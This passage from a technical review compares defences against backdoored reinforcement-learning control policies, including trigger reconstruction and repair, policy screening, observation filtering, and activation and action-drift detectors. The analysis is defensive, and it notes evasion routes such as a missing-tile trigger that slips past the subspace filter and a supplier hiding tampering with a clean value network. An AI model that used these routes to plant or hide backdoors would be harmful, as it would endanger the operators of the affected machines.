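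$$y \approx \sum_t w_t f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is a number that the method computes for step $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that step. In a lost episode, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

The next step is to find out which part of the observation drove the policy's action at those moments. SHINE searches for a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that hides as much of the observation as possible while the policy still chooses the same action. In simplified form, with $\odot$ for multiplication element by element, the search is

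$$\max_m\; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t \odot m) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The reconstructed trigger is the average of whatever remains visible. For pixel patches, the method discards any result that covers more than about 5% of the observation. The reconstructions matched the real triggers almost perfectly in Pong and Breakout, with F1 scores of 0.998 and 0.997, compared with 0.268 and 0.296 for Neural Cleanse.

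When the trigger consists of an opponent's moves, the defender can search for it by playing against the policy. *PolicyCleanse* freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent that earns reward whenever the policy loses it. The opponent acts for 10 steps against two-legged bodies or 40 against four-legged ones, then stands still for 50 steps because the damage takes time to show. If a two-legged body falls over during this period, the opponent's moves count as a trigger. Four-legged bodies rarely fall, so for them the moves count only if the policy's loss of reward is far outside the range seen in 500 games against an inactive opponent.

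The experimenters tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies in each of four contests. A single search often failed, with success rates as low as 11.6% for four-legged bodies and 36.6% for two-legged ones, depending on the type of backdoor. A defender therefore has to repeat the search from different starting situations. If the searches were independent, a 95% chance of finding a trigger would require 25 searches at the lower rate and 7 at the higher one. With 500 starting situations, the method classified every policy correctly.

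A later comparison is less favourable to PolicyCleanse. *Plan2Cleanse* gave each search 1,000 training episodes, and PolicyCleanse succeeded in 60.9% of searches in the two-legged race and 59.5% in the four-legged one. Random moves succeeded only 3% of the time in the two-legged race, but they reached 58.6% in the four-legged race, so the learned search added hardly anything there. In a simulated mobile network, PolicyCleanse's success rate ranged from 94.9% for the backdoors that responded most readily to their triggers to 12.1% for those that responded least readily.

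### Retraining the policy

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the policy with a reconstructed trigger present and the true rewards in place, so that it would learn to play well despite the trigger. The policy learned to ignore the reconstructed trigger but still responded to the real one, because the two were not similar enough.

However, the reconstructed and real triggers strongly activated many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore feeds the reconstructed trigger to the network and resets the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero before retraining. In Q*bert, policies repaired this way scored 12,694 with the real trigger present, while policies retrained without the reset scored 0.

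Retraining can also damage normal play. To prevent this, BIRD limits how far the new policy $\hat\pi$ may depart from the old policy $\pi$ on clean observations:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\; \eta(\hat\pi, \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities to all actions and grows as the probabilities move apart.

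SHINE retrains in a similar way but has no clean environment to take clean observations from. It compares the masked part of each observation with the reconstructed trigger and treats the observation as clean if they differ enough. The aim is to raise the return $\hat\eta$ in the operating environment while keeping the return $\eta$ in a clean environment nearly constant:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\; \hat\eta(\hat\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\eta(\hat\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le \epsilon.$$

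Yuan and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for both parts. For the operating environment, they use an established result on policy updates to argue that the return will not fall. For the clean environment, they state that

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)| \le C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

for some constant $C$. A repaired policy that acts almost like the original on every clean observation should thus earn almost the same return.

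The guarantee covers only returns, so a policy that still reacted to the trigger exactly as before would satisfy it. It also does not ensure that the reconstructed trigger is correct. The inequality requires a limit on the maximum divergence, but the algorithm limits only the average, which it computes over observations that it has itself classified as clean.

The bound is also mathematically invalid, because no fixed constant $C$ works for every policy change. Consider a game with a single state and two actions, one worth 1 point and the other 0, and a policy that chooses each half the time. Raising the probability of the better action by 0.01 raises the expected reward by 0.01, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002, so $C$ must be at least 50. For a change of 0.001, $C$ must be at least 500, and it keeps growing as the change shrinks. Replacing the divergence with its square root makes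 the bound valid, but much looser for small changes. At the limit of 0.01 that SHINE uses, the square root is 0.1. BIRD relies on the same inequality to justify its own limit.

PolicyCleanse repairs a policy by taking games it lost, replacing the harmful actions with better ones found through further play, and training the policy to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. This gave a win rate at least 3 percentage points higher than an earlier fine-tuning method did. When *Plan2Cleanse* repeated the repair on two-legged bodies, the win rate with the trigger present rose only from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for a clean policy.

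### How much performance comes back

The table shows average scores, or win rates for You Shall Not Pass, before and after repair. The papers use different policies and scoring scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. Chen and colleagues also show the trigger at every step, whereas Yuan and colleagues show it at random steps.

| Game | Method and source | Without trigger | With trigger |
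|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | BIRD, Chen and colleagues | 298 → 320 | 8 → 269 |
| Breakout | BIRD, repeated in *Plan2Cleanse* | 22.9 → 19.9 | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE, Yuan and colleagues | 22.3 → 25.4 | 16.4 → 28.6 |
| Pong | BIRD, repeated in *Plan2Cleanse* | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.96 |
| Pong | SHINE, Yuan and colleagues | 0.68 → 0.73 | −0.01 → 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD, Chen and colleagues | 610 → 529 | 19 → 543 |
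| Space Invaders | SHINE, Yuan and colleagues | 685 → 835 | 108 → 833 |
| You Shall Not Pass | BIRD, Chen and colleagues | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | SHINE, Yuan and colleagues | 49.8% → 49.5% | 17.9% → 48.2% |

BIRD restores most of the lost performance, and *Plan2Cleanse* confirms that it works when tested by people other than its developers. It lowers performance in some games, for example reducing the trigger-free Space Invaders score by 13%. Ordinary fine-tuning in a clean environment does not work as well, and left the Breakout score with the trigger at about 11. The policy never encounters the trigger during this retraining, so nothing trains it to change its response.

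Part of SHINE's improvement may come from extra training. In Space Invaders, the repaired policy scored higher than the original even without the trigger, so the original had room to improve. Retraining the original in the operating environment, without reconstructing any trigger, raised the score there from 108 to 639. But in Pong, the same kind of retraining barely helped with the trigger present and cut the trigger-free score from 0.68 to 0.29, so reconstructing the trigger seems to matter.

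It is unclear how far users can rely on SHINE's figures. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's Atari results, using the official code and after several emails with SHINE's first author about the settings, and leaves SHINE out of its comparison. The paper gives no scores for the attempt, so the size of the gap is unknown, and it does not report trying the MuJoCo contests. Until another group reproduces the published performance, the SHINE rows in the table are best treated as what the method can achieve when its developers run it.

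### Screening whole policies

A user who can choose between several suppliers may not need a repair. It is enough to recognise a backdoored policy and reject it. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, held competitions in which teams built detectors for this purpose. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report three rounds with control policies:

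| Task | Trigger | Policies | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | Cross of lava squares | 296 | 0.989 |
| Remembering an object in a maze | Pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 |
| Driving a simulated robot to a target | Bystanders that flank or follow the robot | 80 | 0.950 |

These are strong results against in-distribution triggers, although the averages include only detectors that met a quality threshold. The detectors were less accurate on policies that performed well, and a supplier of a backdoored policy has a strong incentive to make it perform well. In the driving task, they correctly classified only 84% of the policies that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one test environment, compared with 94% of those with lower success rates.

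Some detectors examine only the weights. One selects the parts of the network that best separate clean from backdoored policies and feeds them to a linear classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.89 in the lava task. Such a detector needs no environment and classifies a new policy quickly, but it must first be trained on many labelled policies (more than 200 in that round). Someone who has downloaded one unusual policy will rarely have them.

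Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, look for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates observations when it chooses an action. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the method needs a labelled set of clean and backdoored policies. That set could be reused, because Acharya, Zhou and colleagues report that the method detects backdoored policies from the TrojAI benchmarks even in new environments and with modified network architectures. The method outputs a probability that the policy has a backdoor, which is enough to reject the policy, but it doesn't identify a trigger that a repair method could use.

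### What the methods take for granted

| Method | Policy weights | Value network | Environment | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Clean | Visible loss of reward |
| SHINE | Yes | Only in some team games | One in which the attacker sets off the backdoor | Visible loss of reward; failed episodes |
| PolicyCleanse | Only for repair | No | A contest to play against the policy | Visible loss of reward |
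| Weight screening | Yes | No | None | Many labelled policies |

BIRD needs the policy's value network, which a supplier may leave out. A dishonest supplier could also attach the value network from a clean policy, which would hide the falsified rewards. Chen and colleagues discuss how to extend BIRD to both cases.

All three repair methods also depend on a visible loss of reward. Yuan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attack which does not greatly reduce the return has failed and is hardly worth defending against. That is true in Breakout, where only the score matters. But if a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels delivered on time, a trigger could make the robot leave a door unlocked without lowering its reward. *Plan2Cleanse* suggests adding penalties for such outcomes to the reward during the search, which helps with any harm the defender has thought of in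 advance.

### Offline repair against the requirements

SHINE needs about 12 hours to reconstruct the trigger and 5 hours to retrain the policy on one graphics card. PolicyCleanse takes two to six hours for the search and about two for the repair. Each new version of the policy could contain a new backdoor, so the defender has to repeat the process after every update. These times matter little if the policy stays the same for a year, but a team that updates its policy daily would spend about 17 of every 24 hours running SHINE.

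False alarms matter less before deployment than at run time, because they may lead to hours of unnecessary retraining but do not interrupt a machine in motion. Users can also apply SHINE to every policy without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on clean policies, scores without the trigger hardly changed in most games, and in Breakout they fell from 27.5 to 26.3.

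SHINE only partly counts as an offline defence, because it learns from attacks that have already happened. Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defence. It can identify the time steps that probably contained the trigger only after the episode is over and its result is known, so it cannot interrupt an attack. In Pong, it still worked well with 20 lost games and 180 won ones, but letting a car crash 20 times to collect the same evidence would be unacceptable.

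Unknown triggers are the most serious problem, because the methods repair only what they reconstruct. BIRD favours small, solid patches, and SHINE was designed for patches with a fixed shape and position, though both can also handle an opponent's moves with some changes. PolicyCleanse considers only an opponent's moves. BIRD and SHINE also assume that the policy has a single backdoor, so finding one trigger does not rule out another. Newer attacks have defeated both methods.

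A user also has no direct way to check a repair. The experimenters could test their repaired policies with the real trigger because they had planted it, but a user has only the reconstruction, and testing with that can be misleading. In BIRD's experiments, Q*bert policies retrained without resetting any neurons learned to cope with the reconstructed trigger, yet the real one still reduced their score to 0. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole TrojAI programme that repair can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that the network is completely clean.

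## Can a trigger be recognised in the observation or in the network's activations?

At runtime, a defender who knows what normal observations look like can remove or flag whatever does not fit. The defender can do the same with the activations that an observation produces inside the network. Both methods need only a record of normal operation, so they avoid reconstructing the trigger, which is the least reliable step in offline repair. However, the trigger has to differ from that record in a way the method can measure.

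### Filtering every observation

The numbers in an observation rarely vary independently. In Breakout, some pixels never change, and all the pixels of a brick disappear together when the ball hits it. Normal screens therefore occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. Bharti and colleagues use this to build a filter in four steps:

1. Run the policy for $n$ episodes in a clean environment and take one observation $s_j$ from each, written as a list of $D$ numbers.
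2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$, which records how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of this matrix and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of observations, which for a screen means a pattern of pixels. Its eigenvalue is the average squared size of that pattern in normal observations.
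4. Keep the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Together they span the safe subspace.

At run time, the policy receives $Ps$ instead of the observation $s$, where $P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top$ is the projection onto the safe subspace. The projection keeps the part of the observation that the chosen patterns can reproduce and deletes the rest.

This filter raises no alarms, so it has no detection delay and needs no fallback action. This helps when a single action decides the outcome. In a small example from Bharti and colleagues, the policy first chooses between left and right. Going right earns 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards, while going left earns nothing immediately but has a long-term return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 points if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. One triggered observation at the start makes the policy go right, and the attacker never has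 to show the trigger again. A detector that waits for the reward to drop would not catch this at first, because the immediate reward is higher than it would have been without the trigger.

### One trigger that the filter removes and one that it misses

A made-up screen with three pixels is enough to show how the filter works. The pixels stand for an upper brick, a lower brick and a corner. A brick has the value 1 until the ball destroys it and 0 afterwards, and the corner is always 0. Suppose that the ball always destroys the lower brick first. The normal screens are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). If they are equally common, the covariance matrix is

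$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 0.873, 0.127 and 0. The zero belongs to the corner, which never varies. A filter that keeps the other two directions ($d = 2$) leaves both bricks as they are and sets the corner to 0.

| Screen | Before the filter | After, with $d = 2$ | After, with $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, both bricks present | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1.17, 0.72, 0) |
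| Normal, lower brick destroyed | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.45, 0) |
| Trigger: corner lit | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1.17, 0.72, 0) |
| Trigger: only the upper brick missing | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.45, 0.28, 0) |

The filter with $d = 2$ removes the lit corner completely. It leaves the screen with the missing upper brick unchanged, although that screen never occurs in normal play. This happens because the safe subspace contains every weighted sum of normal screens, including those the game cannot produce, and (0, 1, 0) equals (1, 1, 0) minus (1, 0, 0).

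A stricter filter does not solve the problem. Setting $d = 1$ makes the missing-brick trigger fainter but also distorts normal screens. For instance, after the ball has destroyed the lower brick, the policy still receives a value of 0.45 for that brick.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose while an attacker is showing it triggers. The proof assumes that the policy performs optimally without a trigger, and that three further conditions hold:

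- Normal observations stay within fixed bounds in the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare everywhere. A constant $K$ measures how rare.
- The policy's action probabilities change gradually, so that $\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert_1 \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert_2$ for some constant $L$.
- The trigger changes the observation only in the discarded directions, and the average size of a triggered observation is at most $B$.

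Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $V^*$ be the best possible expected return, and let $V_P$ be the filtered policy's expected return in the presence of triggers. Then, with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$V^* - V_P \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon,$$

provided that the defender has collected at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C\, d\, B^2 L^2 K^4 \lVert\Sigma\rVert_2^2}{g^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{p}\right)$$

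clean observations. Here $g = \lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1}$ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one discarded, and $C$ is a fixed constant.

The central step of the proof is that the filter removes any disturbance $f$ that lies entirely in the discarded directions. Since $P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps$, the policy receives the same input as it would without the trigger. The two terms of the limit cover the remaining losses. The square root measures the normal information that the filter discards, and $\varepsilon$ covers errors in estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample. Because the disturbance may depend on everything that has happened so far, the guarantee includes sequential triggers, provided the disturbance stays in the discarded directions at every step.

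The guarantee is too loose to help a defender decide how much data to collect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. Suppose the defender accepts an estimation error of 10 in Breakout, where $D$ is 28,224 and $d$ is about 20,000. Even if every other factor in the formula were 1, the theorem would require more than 500 trillion observations, while the experiments needed tens of thousands.

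Sensor noise is a more practical concern. An Atari screen has no noise, so many directions have an eigenvalue of zero or almost zero, and the filter can delete them without harm. A real camera adds a little noise to every pixel, which gives every direction some variance. If the roughly 8,000 discarded directions each had a standard deviation of 0.01, the square root would be about 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first term would then be about 9,000 times $L$, even though no policy's return can exceed 100 in this environment. The filter might still work, but the theorem would no longer guarantee anything useful unless $L$ were very small, and the attacker, who trains the policy, has no reason to keep it small.

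### Results in two Atari games

Bharti and colleagues first tested the filter on a version of the game Boxing in which the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory instead of the screen. One byte is always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255. The backdoored policy then walked up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. A filter with 24 directions restored normal performance after about two dozen clean observations.

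In Breakout, each observation consists of four screens of 84 × 84 pixels. The trigger was a 6 × 6-pixel square at the top left, and it made the paddle stop moving. The experimenters kept the roughly 20,000 directions with eigenvalues of at least $10^{-10}$. With enough clean observations, the filtered policy again scored as well as it did without a trigger. Each result is an average over four trials of only five games each.

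A set of $n$ observations spans at most $n$ directions, so a safe subspace with 20,000 directions requires at least 20,000 observations. When Vyas repeated the experiment, the filter began to work at about 21,000. With fewer observations, the filter deletes parts of normal screens, and if the defender keeps too many directions, part of the trigger gets through.

Other systems may need far less data. *ORAN-DEFEND*, which also assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, reports full recovery with as few as 8 clean observations from a radio network. This suggests that a few directions were enough to describe the radio network's normal operation.

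The size of the subspace might also explain why the filter badly damaged normal play in Breakout in Yu and colleagues' experiments but hardly affected it in *Plan2Cleanse*. Too small a sample of clean observations would greatly reduce the score without triggers. A defender can check for this by adding observations until that score stops rising.

### A missing tile defeats the filter

Vyas and colleagues tested the assumption that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. Their trigger was a tile missing from Breakout's wall of bricks, a gap that the ball can practically never produce. They planted the backdoor with the method of Kiourti and colleagues, as Bharti and colleagues had, so the two experiments differed mainly in the shape of the trigger.

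The filter removed a white square in the corner, as before, and the score recovered. But it failed against the missing tile at all ten sample sizes, from 2,048 to 36,864 observations. The score never rose clearly above that of an unprotected policy, and the gap left by the tile was still visible on the filtered screen.

In the three-pixel example, normal games contain screens with many different combinations of destroyed bricks, and subtracting one such screen from another can leave the pattern of a single missing brick. More clean data cannot help, because each new observation either leaves the safe subspace unchanged or enlarges it.

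Changing the number of directions the filter keeps did not help much either. Vyas and colleagues tested up to 28,000 and saw a slight improvement above 25,000. At 28,000, the filter discards only 224 of 28,224 directions and hardly changes the screen, so the improvement probably has another cause.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which covers only triggers in the discarded directions. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it lies in those directions, and an attacker who knows about the filter can choose one that does not. Triggers made of an opponent's moves are also outside the theorem, because they change the true state of the game and not just the policy's view of it. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the filter as a defence for single-agent settings only.

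### Is the filter fast enough?

Most or all of the several days that Vyas and colleagues needed for the filter went into preparation, which does not by itself make a filter slow to run.

Collecting the observations probably accounts for much more of the long preparation than finding the eigenvectors does. At one observation per episode, collecting 32,768 observations means playing 32,768 games. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, or about 20 trillion for Breakout, which a fast processor can finish in minutes. The code in the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*, which accompanies the paper, also builds and tests a separate filter for each of several sample sizes.

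Yu and colleagues put the preparation time at 0.93 hours, which is plausible for a single filter. Bharti and colleagues found that taking several observations from the same episode also works if the defender collects about twice as many observations. At 50 decisions a second, recording 65,536 observations takes 22 minutes. Differences in sampling could therefore explain most of the gap between Yu and colleagues' preparation time and that of Vyas and colleagues, but this is a guess because Vyas and colleagues do not break down their time.

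Each projection takes on the order of $D^2$ operations, so the time per step depends on the size of the observation. For a robot with 50 sensor readings, that is 2,500 multiplications, which is negligible. For Breakout, the matrix $P$ has about 800 million entries, or 3.2 GB at four bytes each. A computer that reads 100 GB per second would need 32 ms just to read the matrix once, longer than the 20 ms control period of many robots. Computing only the discarded part of the observation and subtracting it would take about 40% fewer multiplications in this case. A powerful graphics card would need only a few milliseconds, but few small robots carry one.

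### Testing altered copies of an observation

A defence for image classifiers can also test an input without knowing the trigger, by altering the input and checking whether the output changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) overlays various image patterns on each incoming picture. A normal picture becomes hard to recognise, so the classifier's labels vary. If the picture contains a trigger, it often still works under the overlay, and the classifier keeps giving the attacker's label.

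*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) describes the procedure for other kinds of data as well. The defender makes $N$ copies of the input, disturbs each in a different way and measures how much the predicted labels vary, using the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of copies that receive label $k$. If ten copies are spread evenly over five labels, $H$ is 2.32. If nine of the ten receive the same label, $H$ is 0.47. An entropy below a chosen limit counts as a sign of a trigger.

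*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and scores the image by the share of scaled copies that keep the original label. If four of five copies keep it, the score is 0.8. Images with a trigger tend to score higher than normal ones. The method needs only the predicted labels. One version also works without any clean examples, which is attractive for control because a clean environment can be hard to guarantee.

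Both tests depend on normal outputs changing when the input changes, but a control policy's outputs often don't. While the ball in Breakout is far away, the policy may keep the paddle still on almost any screen. The outputs would then agree across all copies, and a harmless step would look like a triggered one. A backdoor that makes the policy act at random makes a triggered step look harmless, because varied outputs look normal.

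The alterations also cause problems. Laying one Breakout screen over another produces two balls and two paddles, and may fill in the missing tile that serves as the trigger. Doubling a robot's joint angle makes the observation describe a different posture, for which a different action may well be correct.

Ten copies require ten additional runs of the policy network at every step, but the extra computation may be acceptable because the computer can process them together and many control networks are small.

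Even for pictures, low entropy is not a reliable sign of a trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) compared 20 pictures with and without a trigger and found very similar entropies, and STRIP flagged none of the pictures.

### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks normal on the screen must still change the policy's action, so it must change something inside the network. Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of the trigger in the activations, the numbers that the neurons output for each observation.

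Vyas and colleagues used the grid world of Ashcraft and Karra, with the lava cross as the trigger. The policy can see seven squares ahead and three to each side. They trained one clean and one backdoored policy, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes. They then recorded the activations of 256 neurons in the backdoored policy, taking 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view.

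Vyas and colleagues compared the two groups by applying the Mann–Whitney U test to each neuron. The test ranks all of a neuron's activations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Dividing the U statistic by the number of possible pairs with one activation from each group gives the neuron's AUROC as a detector. They report significant differences at the 5% level and conclude that a defender could detect the trigger.

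Statistical significance is weak evidence here. With samples this large, a neuron with an AUROC of only about 0.514 passes the test, although it would be almost useless as a detector. Vyas acknowledges in the 2025 thesis that nearly every neuron appears significant and that the large sample may be the reason. The size of the differences is more convincing. Some neurons' activations stayed close to zero when the goal was in view but varied widely when the trigger was in view.

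The comparison also doesn't establish what these neurons respond to. Even a clean policy might represent a lava cross and a green goal square differently. Recording the clean policy's activations in front of the same lava crosses would help distinguish a response to the backdoor from a response to an unusual arrangement of lava.

### Nine simple detectors

Vyas and colleagues built a simple detector from these activations. It learns a normal range for each of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes. The lower limit is the 0.5th, 1st or 2nd percentile of the clean activations, and the upper limit is the 98th, 99th or 99.5th. Combining the three lower limits with the three upper ones gives nine detectors. Each counts the activations that fall outside their range and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold, which the researchers varied from 1 to 80.

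The figures of 92% recall and 3% false positives come from the detector with limits at 2% and 98%. The thesis gives the AUROC of all nine:

| Lower limit | Upper limit 98% | Upper limit 99% | Upper limit 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The choice of limits hardly matters, which is encouraging because a defender has to choose them without knowing the trigger. This is also the only result in this section against an in-distribution trigger that a filter on the observations would probably miss.

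However, the reported recall and false-positive rate are probably too optimistic. The detectors learned their ranges from clean episodes only, but Vyas and colleagues tried 720 combinations of limits and threshold and chose the one with the highest F1 score. Computing that score requires triggered episodes, which a real defender does not have. A defender could instead set the threshold so that, for example, 3% of clean episodes exceed it, and accept the resulting recall.

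The choice of neurons may have introduced a similar bias. The thesis calls the 64 neurons "selected" and recommends using those whose activations differ most between trigger and goal. If the experimenters chose them this way, the trigger influenced the detector's design as well as its threshold, and the AUROC would also be too high. A fair test would require choosing the neurons without using the trigger, or developing the detector on one trigger and testing it on another.

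The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many episodes contain the trigger. A recall of 92%, a false-positive rate of 3% and an F1 score of 0.94 are consistent only if roughly half the test episodes contained it. If one episode in 1,000 did, only about one alarm in 34 would be real at the same recall and false-positive rate.

In the thesis, Vyas calls the detector Neural Watchdog and describes it as a real-time framework, but the method and main results are the same as in the 2024 paper. Vyas states the limits more openly in the thesis, noting that some neurons have overlapping ranges and could cause false alarms, and that the best settings may differ between environments and networks. All the detection tests used one grid world, although the trigger appeared in more than ten arrangements. The tests covered only a backdoor learned in training, not one that an attacker had written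 directly into the weights.

### From whole episodes to single steps

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how long the detector takes to run. It is probably very fast, because the network computes the activations anyway and the detector only compares each of 64 numbers with two limits. A robot's computer could do this in a small fraction of a control period, if the defender has access to the activations.

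The larger obstacle is that the detector classifies whole episodes. Vyas argues in the thesis that averages over an episode are too coarse for real-time detection, but the detector's results are still per episode. The program in the Alan Turing Institute's repository records activations at every step, so the data for a faster decision exist. However, the detection delay is not reported, so it is unclear whether an alarm would come in time.

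In this grid world, an alarm would have to come very quickly. The 1,000 triggered episodes produced 3,219 samples, which suggests that the trigger was in view for only about three steps per episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so an alarm raised at the end is too late to prevent it.

The detector's threshold is also unsuitable for a machine that runs continuously. The limits are set at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so about 4% of normal activations fall outside them, or roughly 2.6 of the 64 neurons at each step. This hardly matters in the clean recordings, which contain only about five steps per episode. But if the detector kept adding these activations to its count, the count would pass even the highest threshold of 80 after about 31 normal steps, or 0.6 seconds at 50 decisions a second.

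A continuous version of the detector would have to limit its count to the last few steps. A short window would allow an early alarm but give less evidence for each decision. The defender would have to measure how many false alarms it produces per hour. A longer window might suit sequential triggers better. In the Bentham's Gaze post, Vyas and colleagues suggest using sequences of activations against such triggers, but they have tested the detector only on the lava cross, an instant trigger.

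## Can a backdoor be recognised from the policy's actions?

The missing tile got past the filter because combinations of normal screens could reproduce it. The behaviour that follows a trigger is harder to disguise. An attacker can choose almost any pattern as a trigger, but a backdoor does no harm unless it changes the policy's actions. A detector that monitors those actions therefore needs no description of the trigger.

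Two detectors published in 2026 use this approach. BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, checks the probabilities the policy assigns to its actions. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, checks whether an action is familiar in the situation where the policy chose it.

### A drift score for action probabilities

BehaviorGuard starts from a recording of clean operation. For each action $k$, the defender computes the average probability $\mu_k$ that the policy gave to the action, and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At run time, each step receives a drift score

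$$b_t = \tfrac12\left(z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2\right), \qquad z_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at time step $t$, $K$ is the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In a made-up example, a policy can stay, go left or go right. When no trigger is present, the average probabilities of these actions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

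| Step | Stay | Left | Right | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Unusually sure about staying | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Triggered, target action is right | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 33.8 |

Most of the triggered step's score comes from the action "right", because its probability normally stays close to 0.2.

The formula does not use the observation, which is a serious weakness if the policy is close to deterministic. Suppose the policy always gives one action a probability of 1, and it stays on 60% of clean steps, goes left on 20% and goes right on 20%. The averages are the same as before, but the standard deviations rise to 0.49, 0.40 and 0.40. Every step to the right now scores 2.9, whether the ball is on the right or a trigger is on the screen. Steps to the left score the same, so 40% of clean steps have this score and no useful threshold can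 separate the triggered ones. Real policies lie between these two examples, so a defender should check how spread out the action probabilities are before relying on the score.

### A verdict on the policy and a flag for each step

BehaviorGuard uses the drift score to give a verdict on the policy after a complete run and to flag individual steps during a run.

The verdict combines the run's average drift score with a measure of how many scores are rare. To find the rare ones, BehaviorGuard estimates how densely the scores cluster around each value. It places a small bell curve $\varphi$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ scores and adds up the curves:

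$$\hat f(b) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi\!\left(\frac{b-b_i}{h}\right).$$

The tail statistic is the share of steps whose density is below the 5th percentile of densities in clean operation.

The tail statistic responds to brief triggers and the average score to long ones. In a run of 100 steps where 96 have a score of 0.6 and 4 have a score of 5, with $h = 0.5$, the density is 0.77 at the common score and 0.03 at the rare one. With a density limit of 0.05, the tail statistic is 4%. If the trigger lasted for half the run, 50 steps would have a score of 5, and the density at that score would rise to 0.40. The tail statistic would fall to zero because these scores would no longer be rare, but the average score would rise from 0.8 to 2.8.

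BehaviorGuard then expresses both measures as the number of standard deviations above their clean averages, adds them and divides by $\sqrt 2$. It flags the policy as potentially backdoored if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 also exceeds this limit. A user can reject a policy based on this verdict, but the verdict comes too late to prevent harm in the run that produced it.

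BehaviorGuard flags a step if its drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores, and it begins to replace actions after five flags in a row.

Yu and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.90 in each of four Atari games, which they interpret as showing that BehaviorGuard reliably separates clean from backdoored policies. They do not report what share of triggered steps it flags or how long it takes to flag them. The evidence that the flag works is therefore indirect, and consists mainly of good scores in triggered games when BehaviorGuard replaces actions.

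In one experiment, the defended Breakout score stayed between 503 and 518 as a quantile $q$ varied from 0.95 to 0.995. This quantile probably sets the threshold for the flag. If so, a defender could reduce the share of harmless steps that are flagged from 5% to 0.5% with little change in score. That would be valuable because false alarms are one of the main obstacles to using such a detector.

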